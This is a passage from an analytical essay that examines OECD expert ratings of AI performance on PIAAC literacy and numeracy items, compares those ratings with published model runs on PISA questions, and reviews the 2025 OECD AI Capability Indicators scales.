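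The returning experts' ratings count against another of the OECD's suggestions, that experts overestimated AI in 2016 because they knew too little about its mathematical abilities. If better information had corrected an overestimate, the returning experts should have lowered their ratings. Only Rus lowered his by more than three points, and he gave a different reason. The experts who left after 2016 may have been too optimistic, but the OECD cannot check this because those experts did not answer again.

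### The newcomers

The returning experts' average rose, so the fall in the group average must come from the experts who took part only once. Most of the five who joined in 2021 gave low ratings. The OECD counts four pessimists and four optimists among that year's 11 experts. The returning experts include three of the optimists (Forbus, Spohrer and Hobbs) and one of the pessimists (Rus), which leaves three pessimists, one optimist and one person in between among the newcomers.

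Elsewhere the OECD counts five pessimists in the same round, which would mean four of the five newcomers were pessimists. On either count, the newcomers averaged below 50%, even if each was at the top of their camp's range. The returning experts averaged 67%.

Replacing experts can therefore explain much of the decline, but this explanation overlaps with the one about general systems. A new expert may give a low rating because they doubt AI or because they think the task requires a general system. The change of experts and the change in how experts read the task are listed as separate causes at the start, but we can't separate their effects for experts who answered only once.

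The choice of experts already mattered greatly in the pilot. Davis, Forbus and Graesser, the three most sceptical about AI's numeracy, expected AI to solve 40% of the hardest items by 2026. The full group thought that AI could already solve 75% of them. A panel of only those three would have given a much lower first rating, so later ratings could have risen steeply.

The majority-vote results differ just as sharply between the returning experts and the full groups. Among the six returning experts, the share of items rated solvable by AI rose from about 70% to 86% at Level 2 and below, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. At Level 3, the share therefore rose 39 points among the returning experts, while it fell 19 points in the full groups.

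The rise among the returning experts is no more reliable than the fall. In 2021 Forbus, Spohrer and Hobbs said Yes to nearly everything, and Rus said No to nearly everything. If all six experts gave a definite answer, an item usually passed if either Graesser or Davis said Yes. If both said No, the vote was usually tied at three to three, and the item was excluded from the calculation. An item could fail only if Forbus, Spohrer or Hobbs said No, which they rarely did, so a score of 93% at Level 3 was close to inevitable.

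### How thin majorities enlarged the fall

In the full group, the experts split into opposing camps, so the votes were very close. At least two-thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy items, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy items. They reached that level of agreement on four of the 20 items at Level 3 and one of the six at Level 4 and above. The OECD considers the items with such agreement too few to evaluate AI's numeracy.

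The average majority shrank from 74% in 2016 to 62% in the later ratings. In those ratings, 12% of the answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", which leaves about 13 definite votes per item. If 13 people voted by coin toss, the larger side would average 61% of the votes. The experts' votes were split about as evenly as random ones, but the experts were not guessing. Many of them gave nearly the same answer to every item, and the optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out.

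Part of the drop in agreement comes from the larger panel, because the average majority expected from random voting shrinks as more people vote. In 2016 a typical numeracy item probably had eight or nine definite votes, and random voting would then give an average majority of 64%. Agreement was about ten points above chance in 2016 and one point above it later. At Level 4 and above, however, the average majority in 2016 was only 64%, about what chance would give. The 35-point fall in rated ability at that level is therefore a difference between two rounds in which the experts were almost evenly divided.

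According to the OECD, a single vote usually decided whether AI passed an item at Level 3 and above. AI failed ten items at these levels in the later ratings. If it failed most of them by seven votes to six, one expert changing from No to Yes could have reversed those verdicts. Rus changed from Yes to No on most of the test. His change of interpretation lowered the average rating of the 15 experts by less than five points, but it could have reversed several verdicts at Level 3, each worth about five points.

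When the OECD averaged the ratings instead of counting majorities, AI's numeracy rating still fell, but by less at Level 3 and above. The averages at these levels were close to 50% because one camp of experts believed that AI could solve nearly all of the harder items and the other believed it could solve almost none. Hardly any of these experts thought AI was moderately good at the harder items, as an average near 50% could suggest.

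The OECD tested whether the experts' averages differed between the two rounds and found no significant difference (t(24) = 0.89, p = 0.19). The p-value again appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test gives about 0.38. The individual ratings therefore don't establish that rated ability fell, but a reader who sees only the headline drop of 14 points will think it needs an explanation in terms of AI.

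### More certainty and less agreement

The experts were more certain of their answers in the later ratings, although they agreed less. In 2016, about half of the numeracy items drew three or more answers of "Maybe" or "Don't know". In 2021 and 2022, only 18% did, even though 15 experts answered instead of 11, which made three such answers more likely.

The OECD suggests that the growth of research may account for both changes. On this account, experts in 2016 had little information about AI and mathematics, so they were unsure but had little to disagree about. Five years later they each knew more, which gave them more grounds for disagreement. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the OECD's statement that the topic received little attention for most of the period.

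A simpler explanation is that the experts interpreted the question differently. An expert who imagines a tool for a single item can be quite sure that a team could build it, while one who imagines a general mathematical reasoner can be equally sure that nobody could, so neither has much reason to answer Maybe. If the experts had agreed on what the question meant but been unsure what the technology could do, more answers should have fallen near the middle of the scale.

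The new five-point answer scale may also have contributed. In literacy, the share of items with many uncertain answers stayed the same, which suggested that the scale made little difference. In numeracy, that share dropped sharply, so the same conclusion can't be drawn. Suppose an item passed by five to three in 2016, with three Maybes from experts who leaned towards No. If those three chose 25% on the newer scale, the item would fail by six to five. Nobody has measured how often this happened, and it cannot explain the two camps, but it would have lowered the numeracy ratings.

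### The September 2022 re-rating

The OECD concluded that its experts needed a clearer question. It wanted to show them more examples of numeracy tasks to convey how varied they could be, but PIAAC has a limited number of items. Instead, it used the document that defines PIAAC's skills to summarise what numeracy covers, where adults use it and what form the tasks take. It added nine example items of low, medium and high difficulty.

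Experts now also had to describe an AI system that could handle the whole domain before they rated how well that system would do on each item. This request came from the earlier discussion, in which experts had argued about possible designs but not everyone had time to present one. The OECD hoped that written descriptions would give the experts a common basis and show what each was assuming.

Some of the original experts tried out the new material in a workshop and found it helpful. They thought one million dollars was too little, and proposed a budget the size of a major commercial AI project's. They also advised letting the imagined team change a task's format to remove trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer, as long as the task still tested the same capability. The OECD adopted both suggestions. It is unclear how the rule on formats would apply to the bottles, since a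 clearer photograph might count either as removing an obstacle or as changing the task.

Four specialists in mathematical reasoning then rated the numeracy items under the new instructions. They were Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for AI, Daniel Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Aviv Keren of the software company Anyword and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski of Kensho Technologies. The OECD chose them for their publications and participation in conferences on the subject. Hendrycks was the lead author of MATH, a set of mathematics problems that the OECD calls the field's leading benchmark.

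Their ratings still diverged. One expert was negative about almost everything and two were in the middle. The OECD's first report describes the remaining expert's ratings as mostly positive, but its later volume describes them as mostly negative. The first description fits the discussion better, because three experts with middle to high ratings argued against one with low ratings.

The four experts' averages in 2022 were somewhat closer together than those of the 11 experts in 2021. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the group mean, was 24 points in 2022 and 35 points in 2021. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, was 2.1 times as large in 2021, but with groups of these sizes the ratio would have to be nearly nine before the usual test ruled out chance. The revised instructions may have reduced disagreement, but the groups were too small to establish whether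 they did.

The discussion is better evidence that the revision worked. The four experts found the exercise clear, knew how broad the imagined system had to be and did not consider the variety of tasks an obstacle to rating a single system. Judging by their comments, the revision removed the ambiguity that had divided the earlier panel, but a different ambiguity arose.

### The year of preparation

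Both versions of the instructions allowed the imagined team up to a year to adapt current techniques. By September 2022 the field was moving so fast that this allowance affected the ratings. Between the two ratings, Google presented Minerva, a language model trained further on quantitative problems, and large laboratories were working on models that process text and images together.

Three of the four specialists thought that AI was close to solving the test and that a development team would probably succeed in less than a year. The fourth gave low ratings because existing techniques could not yet solve it, but agreed that AI probably would within a year. Whether an expert answered Yes or No on an item therefore depended on whether they rated AI at the start of the year or at its end.

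The OECD gives two slightly different accounts of the optimists' reasoning. In one, they expected the team's own engineering to produce the result, which is what the instructions asked experts to consider. In the other, from the OECD's methodology chapter, some experts relied on the surge in research and expected AI as a whole to improve before the year was over. That reasoning goes beyond the instructions, which limited the team to existing techniques, and turns the rating into a one-year forecast.

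Ambiguous instructions do more harm when AI is improving quickly. Suppose that AI can solve 50% of a test today and will be able to solve 52% in a year. Experts who rate today's AI and experts who rate the AI they expect in a year will differ by two points, and nobody will notice the ambiguity. If AI will be able to solve 90% in a year, they will differ by 40 points. Wording that worked well in one round can therefore work badly in the next, and if a series keeps it as progress speeds up, the ratings will increasingly mix current ability with expected progress.

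The OECD's remedy is to shorten the preparation time. This would make ratings of current AI more precise, but it would create another break in the series, because the experts in 2016 and 2021 assumed a longer period. A team with only a few weeks could adapt fewer techniques, so ratings might drop for that reason alone. Another option is to keep the one-year preparation period and state that the team may not use methods published after it begins.

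### Did the instructions and the expertise matter?

The OECD compared the four specialists' ratings with those of the original 11 experts and found similar results by majority vote. The specialists' scores were somewhat higher on the easiest items and at Level 3 and above, while the original group's score was 12 points higher at Level 2. Because these differences were small, the OECD concluded that neither the revised instructions nor the different expertise had substantially affected the group ratings, and it repeated this conclusion in its later volume.

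The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the state of AI had changed as well:

*difference between the groups = effect of the instructions + effect of the expertise + nine months of progress in AI + chance*

The near-zero net change in ratings could be the sum of larger effects that offset each other. The progress in those nine months, which the OECD describes as major steps, should have raised the ratings, as should the larger budget and the freedom to change a task's format. If all three did, something must have lowered the ratings by a similar amount. The request to describe one system for the whole domain is an obvious candidate, since experts who imagined general systems had given low ratings all along. More sceptical specialists or chance could have had the same effect.

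Chance alone could produce a large difference between the two groups' average ratings. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 16 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 37 points on either side of the observed difference. The revision could therefore have changed the average rating by 20 or 30 points undetected. The majority measure is even less stable with four people, because a two-to-two tie removes an item and one changed answer restores it.

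To measure the effect of the revision, the OECD would have needed the same people to answer under both sets of instructions at the same time, or a sample split between the two sets. Having the 11 original experts rate the items again in September 2022 would at least have kept the group the same. None of them had changed a rating after the 2021 discussion, although many knew by then that they had been answering different questions.

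After comparing the two groups, the OECD pooled them. Its charts show 66% as the result for 2021, but that figure combines 11 people who answered in December 2021 with four who answered nine months later. By then AI was better, and the four had instructions that allowed more money and easier formats. They had over a quarter of the votes, enough to decide many items because majorities were usually narrow.

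Leaving out the four added experts would probably not have removed the fall, since their scores at Level 3 and above were somewhat higher than the original group's. But it would have given a cleaner comparison with 2016, between two groups of 11 who had worked under similar instructions. Pooling also makes later rounds harder to compare. If the OECD repeats the original instructions, only 11 of the 15 earlier ratings will be comparable with the new ones, and if it uses the revised instructions, only four will be.

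## Checking the ratings against real test runs

The OECD also asked its experts to predict how AI would do on the PIAAC items in 2026. Anyone who holds the items could now check those forecasts by giving the test to current systems, but no public run appears to cover the full set, and the forecasts can't be strictly scored without one. Researchers have instead tested AI on released items from PISA (Programme for International Student Assessment), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, and their results give a rough idea of how accurate the forecasts are.

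### The forecasts for 2026

| Forecasters | Literacy, Level 3 | Literacy, Level 4 and above | Numeracy, Level 3 | Numeracy, Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts in 2016 | 91% | 80% | 86% | 40% |
| 11 experts in 2021 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four specialists in 2022 | – | – | 100% | 100% |

Davis, Forbus and Graesser made the 2016 forecasts, which were for 2026. The OECD then cut the forecast horizon from ten years to five, partly because AI was changing so fast that shorter forecasts were more likely to be accurate. The target year was still 2026, so a single test run that year could check every row of the table. If the later forecasts turned out to be more accurate, that would not show that the later group was better at forecasting, because it had five or six more years of evidence.

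All these figures use the majority measure, so a forecast of 100% does not mean that the experts were unanimous. The measure is even cruder with only three forecasters, because an item drops out if one answers Maybe and the other two disagree. The 86% for Level 3 numeracy fits 12 items out of 14 or six out of seven, so at least six of the 20 items at that level must have dropped out. The four specialists each gave one rating for the whole numeracy test, so their row has the same figure twice.

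### The OECD's own runs in 2023

The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* compares students with two versions of GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 answered 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022, and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023. Students answered 51% on average. Both versions did better than the average student in reading and science. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* gives GPT-3.5's reading result as 73%.

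These runs are the closest thing to a check on the ratings of current ability. The OECD describes GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's first model, as a somewhat upgraded version of GPT-3, which the experts of 2021 often had in mind. Those experts rated AI as able to solve 80% of the literacy items, fairly close to GPT-3.5's 73%. In numeracy, the pooled panel's rating was 66%, almost twice GPT-3.5's score in mathematics. The experts therefore ranked the two subjects in the right order. The gap in mathematics doesn't prove that they were too generous, because PISA is a different test and nobody had spent a year adapting GPT-3.5 to it.

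Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, gives a lower figure in *ChatGPT and PISA*, where he writes that ChatGPT answered 28% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in March 2022. The date must be wrong, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. The 28% may come from other tasks, another version of the model or different marking. Direct tests can evidently be as hard to compare as expert ratings when the organisers describe the conditions so briefly.

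### Later runs, with and without images

Many PIAAC numeracy items include a picture or chart, so text-only runs leave out much of the test. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 122 PISA questions from 2012 and earlier, each with an image. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 71% correctly in English and 68% on average across six languages. Error rates were highest on spatial and geometric questions, ranging from 50% to 79% depending on the language.

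Haller and colleagues also tried to place the models on PISA's own scale. They used a Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. GPT-4o scored an estimated 576 points for mathematics in English, against a United States average of 465 in 2022. Haller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models do worse than students in mathematics, which is true of many of the smaller ones but not of GPT-4o on these estimates. They had difficulty values for only some of the questions and ask readers to treat the scores as rough signals. In reading, GPT-4o scored 800, the highest score the method allowed, because it answered every available item correctly.

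*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports results for newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Japan's national school assessment, which includes images. The models averaged about 85% on multiple-choice mathematics. Adding the images helped substantially in science but had mixed effects in mathematics and Japanese. On open questions in Japanese, the best model scored only 0.34 out of 1 on F1, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words can score badly on F1, so 0.34 is not the share of questions the model got right.

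The highest scores come from text-only questions. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 multiple-choice questions (14 in reading and 11 in mathematics), asked five times in each of 43 languages. When the models could reason at length before answering, GPT-5.1 got 95.7% right and Claude 96.6%. These totals imply mathematics scores of at least 90% and 92%, since those would be the scores if every mistake were in mathematics.

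| Run | Items | Best or average result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, March 2023 | PISA mathematics tasks | GPT-4: 40% |
| Haller and colleagues, 2025 | 122 PISA questions with images | GPT-4o: 71% in English |
| Japanese national assessment, 2026 | Multiple-choice mathematics | About 85% on average |
| Sapenov and Savelka, 2026 | 25 PISA questions in text only | Claude Opus 4.5: 96.6% |

The test items changed between runs along with the models, so the last column can't be read as a trend. The same problem arises when a survey changes its questions.

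The 2021 literacy forecasts look close to right. On the 14 reading questions, Claude averaged 98% and GPT-5.1 95% across all settings, including those with little or no reasoning. The three experts from 2016 were probably too cautious about the hardest literacy items. Their figure of 40% for the hardest numeracy items also looks too low, though the evidence is weaker because the runs with images used models from 2025 or earlier. A forecast of exactly 100% is hard to meet in either subject, because a single miss, likely on an item such as the partly hidden bottles, would make it wrong.

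### Why a run cannot simply replace a rating

The experts rated a system that a team could have adapted to the test, while Sapenov and Savelka tested existing models with no instructions except how to format their answers. An existing model's success on an item supports a rating of Yes. A failure is weaker evidence for No, because the hypothetical team might have fixed the problem during its year of preparation. Today's models make the comparison easier in one respect, because one model takes the whole test and it no longer matters much whether an expert was picturing a separate tool for each item.

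Even for a single model, the result depends on the settings. GPT-5.1 scored 78.9% when Sapenov and Savelka turned its reasoning off, almost 17 points less than at the highest setting. The OECD's forecasts have no resolution criteria for which setting counts or whether a system may try an item more than once. The best setting seems the fairest choice, since the experts were judging what AI could do.

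The secrecy of test questions is a more practical obstacle. Sapenov and Savelka went through all the public PISA questions and kept only 25, because they needed official translations and excluded anything with images, interactive parts or free-form answers. A selection like this may be easier for a language model than the full test. The OECD could run the secure PIAAC questions on its own computers, using a model with published weights, but that would leave out many of the strongest systems.

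Public items have the opposite problem, contamination, which means that a model may have seen the questions and answers in its training text. Haller and colleagues checked for this by removing the images. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 60% to 35%, and they took the fall as evidence that the models had not memorised the test. Some memorisation is still possible, because 35% is above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model may need the picture to recognise a question it has seen. They also checked only two small models, not GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's English score was 52% in the main results and 61% in this check, so something other than the images differed between the two.

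The answer format matters too. Some PIAAC items require people to click, which worried the experts in 2021, and some require them to type an answer or highlight it in a text. Most researchers avoid these difficulties by asking the model for a letter or a written answer. Multiple choice also rewards guessing. A system that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

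### How to score the ratings item by item

The OECD has published the individual experts' forecasts for 2026 in online tables. With a run on the PIAAC items, it could therefore score each expert as well as the group. A standard method is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the expert's rating and the outcome, which is 1 if the system solves the item and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose an expert rates each of ten items at 75% and the system solves seven of them. Each solved item adds (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, and each unsolved one adds (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625. The Brier score is therefore (7 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.5625) / 10 = 0.2125.

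| Rating given to all ten items | Brier score if the system solves seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 0.2100 |
| 75% | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 0.3000 |

A rating of 70% would have been slightly better, but the OECD's scale had steps of 25 points, so 0.2125 is the best score for an expert who gives all ten items the same rating. To do better, the expert has to tell the items apart. Someone who gave 100% to the seven solved items and 0% to the other three would get a perfect score of 0.

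The majority measure loses this information. If every expert rates all ten items at 75%, the measure counts each rating as a Yes, and the group's forecast is that AI will solve all ten. Scored as 100% on each item, that forecast gets 0.30, which is worse than the experts' own ratings and worse than answering 50% throughout.

The Brier score would be less informative if AI now solves almost everything. Suppose an expert rated all 56 numeracy items at 100% and the system failed one. The expert's forecast of a perfect result would be wrong, but their Brier score would still be an excellent 0.018. An expert who rated every item at 75% would score 0.071. The scores differ because the first expert was more confident of success, but neither expert showed any knowledge of which item would be hard. The four specialists' single ratings are even harder to learn from, because each can be checked against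 only one outcome.

The ratings also may not be usable as probabilities, because experts who chose 75% may not have meant that they expected to be right three times out of four. Scoring would still show whether items with higher ratings were easier for AI.

### How ratings became claims about adults

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, its report on the 2021 and 2022 ratings, states that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy. The OECD based these figures on the experts' ratings, not on a comparison of a machine's answers with those of adults. It worked out which level of adult proficiency the ratings resembled, then looked up how many adults were at or below that level.

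In literacy, the experts rated AI as good as or better than adults at Level 3 on items of every difficulty. In the first cycle of PIAAC, 54% of adults scored below Level 3, 35% at Level 3 and 10% above it. The 90% figure therefore includes everyone at Level 3 or below. In numeracy, AI looked better than adults at Level 2 on most items and close to adults at Level 3 on some. The range of 57% to 88% seems to come from counting adults up to Level 2 for the lower figure and up to Level 3 for the higher one.

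Each level contains so many people that a small change in AI's placement has a large effect on the claim. If the OECD had decided that AI beat only the adults below Level 3 in literacy, the figure would have been 54% instead of 90%.

The calculation also treats the majority measure as a test score. Adults at Level 3 solve 67% of the literacy items and adults at Level 4 solve 86%, so 80% falls between them. But if every expert had rated every item at 75%, the majority measure would be 100%, well above the adults at Level 4. If the same ratings were read as probabilities, they would imply a score of 75%, which is below those adults. This problem weakens the claim about 90% of adults, as do the disagreements among the experts.

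The OECD then applied the result to work. It found that 27% of workers used literacy daily and were at Level 3, and another 32% used it daily and were below Level 3. It concluded that AI could affect the literacy tasks of 59% of the workforce. It also warned that a PIAAC score means less for a machine than for a person. An adult who does well can usually handle similar tasks in daily life, but a system may do well without having the general skill.

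### The human yardstick moves too

The OECD's 2023 report compared AI with adults from PIAAC's first cycle. In the second cycle, just under 12% of adults reached Level 4 or 5 in literacy, compared with 10% in the first. By the same reasoning, AI with unchanged ratings would outperform about 88% of adults instead of 90%. The participating countries changed between cycles, so this small difference may not reflect a change in adults' skills.

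The share of adults at the top can grow even if adults in general don't improve. Wexler reports in *Scores for Adults Are Dropping on Tests of Basic Skills* that only a few countries did better than before, and most had flat or falling scores. Where scores fall, AI can overtake more adults without improving.

The experts of 2016 and 2021 never rated most of the items in the new cycle's test, and at least 29 of the 57 literacy items they did rate are no longer in use. Running AI on the new test would measure its current performance well, but we could use the results to check the old forecasts only on the items that both tests share. The common PIAAC scale does not solve this, because it links items by how hard people find them.

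Among 15-year-olds, the baseline has moved much further. The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores across its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning. Suppose a system matched the average student of 2015 and never improved. If students' scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, the system would have outperformed 50% of students in 2015 and about 61% in 2025. A report that gave only the share of students outperformed would make this look like progress in AI. Reporting the share of items solved avoids this problem, as long as the items stay the same.

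The result also depends on which people serve as the yardstick. PIAAC covers only the participating countries, most of them fairly rich. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring AI against the population of the whole world. They start from the share of a known group that solved an item, such as the students who took PISA in 2009, and have a language model estimate what share of all people would solve it. They then convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

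*L = −log_B(p)*

With a base *B* of 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and an item that 1% can solve is at level 2. If 20% of a sample but only 5% of the world's population can solve an item, switching from the sample to the world raises its level from 0.7 to 1.3, even though the item and the machine are the same. Romero and colleagues could check their method only by predicting the results of groups that had taken the tests. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the final step, from those groups to the world's population, relies on a language model's estimate of what people can do.

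## The OECD AI Capability Indicators: rating levels on a scale instead of test items

The OECD turned to another method after its numeracy experts had twice disagreed about what they were rating. In June 2025 it released the AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-level scales on which experts place the best AI of the day. The scales cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; metacognition and critical thinking; vision; the manipulation of objects; and the overall intelligence of robots. The OECD calls this first version a beta, and its ratings describe AI as of November 2024.

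### Why the OECD moved away from test items

PIAAC covers only a small part of what people do at work. The OECD first tried to widen this coverage by having experts rate AI on practical tests used to certify workers for occupations. The OECD reports that it also commissioned methods for choosing among AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and combining their results.

Another option was to rate AI on the tasks that make up jobs, as many labour economists do. But there are thousands or tens of thousands of such tasks, and one task usually draws on several abilities that AI may have to different degrees. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* therefore starts from a small number of basic capabilities. It gives PISA and PIAAC a minor role, mainly as inspiration for new tests designed for AI.

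The OECD also expects the scales to last, because human abilities change slowly. Its earlier claims about the share of adults that AI outperforms change whenever adults' scores do. The level descriptions avoid this weakness because they don't include such a share.

### How a scale is built

Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes all aspects of the human ability. The levels in between mark the major steps from one to the other. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers judged the whole framework, and others judged a single scale in their own field.

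Each scale has its own authors. Fourteen people wrote the social interaction scale, and one person wrote the manipulation scale. Two of the experts who had rated AI on PIAAC in both rounds took part. Art Graesser co-wrote the Language scale, and Ken Forbus co-wrote the Problem-solving scale.

The experts could use formal tests, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and they filled the gaps with their own judgement. The evidence is most detailed for vision, where the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly robustly. Half of the sample performed at level 2, three applications reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The vision experts also judged 32 component skills, drawing on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For manipulation, the expert found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower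 levels and none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively.

The rating is the highest level at which the best AI can do what the level describes "accurately and consistently", the standard given in the OECD's executive summary. The three vision applications at level 4 did not meet this standard, so vision is rated at level 3. PIAAC sets a success rate for people (67%), but the OECD attaches none to its standard for AI, so one expert may consider a system dependable if it succeeds 80% of the time and another may want 99%.

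### The Language scale, level by level

Yvette Graham, Graesser and Swen Ribeiro describe language by six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, its modalities (such as text, speech and images), the number of languages, and its abilities to draw on knowledge, to reason and to learn. The table condenses the OECD's published descriptions.

| Level | Meaning | Knowledge and reasoning | Modalities and languages | Learning | Typical task |
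|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | None | Text in one language | Only rules written by people | Keyword search on the web |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language | One body of text; basic problem solving | Two modalities; best-resourced languages | Updates may need a new architecture and retraining | Parsing sentences |
| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right | Several bodies of text; some logic and social reasoning | Most modalities; a variety of languages | Further training improves the model in steps | Scoring essays |
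| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | Knowledge on the scale of the web; complex analysis | All modalities; many languages, including some with little data | Continuous, without major redesign | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Real-time knowledge and critical thinking | Any language, learned on the spot from little data | Lifelong | Describing videos; structured reasoning |

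To link these levels to evidence, the authors sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers distinguish in the field, with at least one major benchmark for each. They placed the most advanced large language models (LLMs), such as the GPT-4o model then behind ChatGPT, at level 3, though the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* calls this a borderline decision between levels 2 and 3. The models had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but they reasoned poorly, made up false information (hallucination) and could not learn as they went along. Apple's Siri assistant got a low level 2.

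Some level descriptions are hard to apply. Dialogue is a typical task for level 4, but the experts put ChatGPT at level 3 when it had already been holding dialogues for two years. They presumably took level 4 to mean dialogue with a firmer grasp of context, but the description does not define how firm.

### All aspects or most aspects

The OECD gives two different rules for awarding a level. In its chapter on method, AI must be able to simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. In its overview of the ratings, "most aspects" is enough. The experts needed the more lenient rule to put LLMs at level 3 in language, because the models' weaknesses in reasoning and learning would have kept them at level 2 under the stricter one.

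The choice also affects how a rating changes over time. The OECD's published ratings do not include a separate level for each dimension of the Language scale. Suppose experts did give a system these levels, and its reasoning improved greatly between two rounds, and then its handling of speech and images improved a little.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
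| Modalities | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Languages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rating if all six must reach the level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rating if at least four must reach it | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The large gain in reasoning changes neither rating. The smaller gain in the third round then raises the lenient rating to level 4, while the strict rating stays at level 2 because of learning. A reader who saw only the lenient ratings would conclude that AI had made no progress and then improved suddenly.

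### What can move a rating besides AI

If the OECD leaves the level descriptions unchanged, a higher rating should mean better AI. But the OECD published a beta version because it wants to revise the scales. After the peer review, it acknowledges limitations including inconsistent benchmarks, overlapping capabilities, and no settled way to treat systems made up of several cooperating agents. In its technical report, the OECD responds to the initial feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta had left out. For most of the other problems, it accepts the criticism in the main report and promises refinements. That is reasonable for a first version, but each revision can itself change the ratings.

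Hallucination is the clearest example of the scales placing related abilities at different levels. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts overcoming hallucination at level 5. The Language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but the scale for metacognition (a system's ability to judge its own thinking) puts critical evaluation of one's knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these levels. Hallucination is also a main reason its experts rated LLMs below level 3 in problem solving. If the OECD moved overcoming hallucination to level 5 on every scale, LLMs' problem-solving rating could rise without any improvement in the LLMs.

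The human standard also varies between scales. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches the world's best creators, while level 5 on the manipulation scale matches a skilled person. The OECD says it will either make these standards consistent or vary them deliberately. If it lowered the top standard for creativity to the general population, the current level 4 would become the top of the scale.

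New benchmarks can have a similar effect even when the wording stays the same. Researchers make benchmarks harder as AI improves, and the Language scale's authors warn that this may change a task's level. A system could then get better at translation while the translation benchmark moves up a level.

A change of experts may matter even more than it did for PIAAC, since one or two people wrote several of the scales. With PIAAC, readers could track the ratings of returning experts, and the OECD could recalculate old ratings under a new rule because it had each expert's answers. But the OECD's overview of the indicators gives one agreed level per scale, without votes or any measure of disagreement. It does name some of the systems behind the ratings, including GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO, so a later panel could rate the same systems again.

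The published chapters already differ by a level in places. The Creativity chapter describes recent AI models as showing novelty and surprise, the marks of level 3, but the overview describes LLMs as typical level 2 systems. In metacognition, one chapter places LLMs at levels 2 to 3 and the other places them at level 2. These differences are as large as the full range of the OECD's ratings, which put AI at level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 in the other five domains.

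### What five levels leave out

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, partly because of how the scales were designed. The OECD acknowledges that it put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. If it had drawn up scales the same way in 2016, the AI of that year would probably have been rated near the middle too. The ratings therefore can't show that AI is as advanced in vision as in language. And if the OECD redraws a scale after AI has moved up it, the rating may drop back to the middle.

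The scale does not show progress within a level. The OECD's example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system from 2017, which found surprising strategies. Going by this example, AI would have been at level 3 in both 2017 and November 2024, although language models that write stories and generate pictures arrived in between. In PIAAC literacy, by contrast, a single item changed the result by about two points.

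The kind of technology that sets the rating can also change. In problem solving, the level 2 rating is based on symbolic systems, which follow explicit logical rules and excel at narrow jobs such as planning deliveries. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates LLMs at only level 1 on this scale, so they could improve by a full level without changing the published rating.

### No bridge to the PIAAC ratings

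The OECD's chapters on the method, the scales and the ratings do not show how to convert between a level and a share of PIAAC items. The scales and PIAAC do have some content in common. Level 3 of the Problem-solving scale includes mathematical problems described in everyday terms, like the word problems in standardised tests for people, and many PIAAC numeracy items fit that description.

Joining the two series would still be a mistake. The pooled panel of 2021 and 2022 judged that AI could solve 66% of the numeracy items, and the 2024 experts rated AI below level 3 in problem solving. These results aren't evidence of another decline, because level 3 also includes inferring people's intentions and making ethical decisions. The PIAAC experts could also assume a year of preparation and a large budget, whereas the scales describe existing AI.

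Forbus took part in both exercises, and his views show how much the question matters. In 2021 he was one of the optimists about numeracy. He and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote in their chapter that LLMs can take on problems in everyday language, as level 3 requires, but are brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they can handle. He could hold both views without having changed his mind about AI.

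### Whether the OECD has updated the ratings

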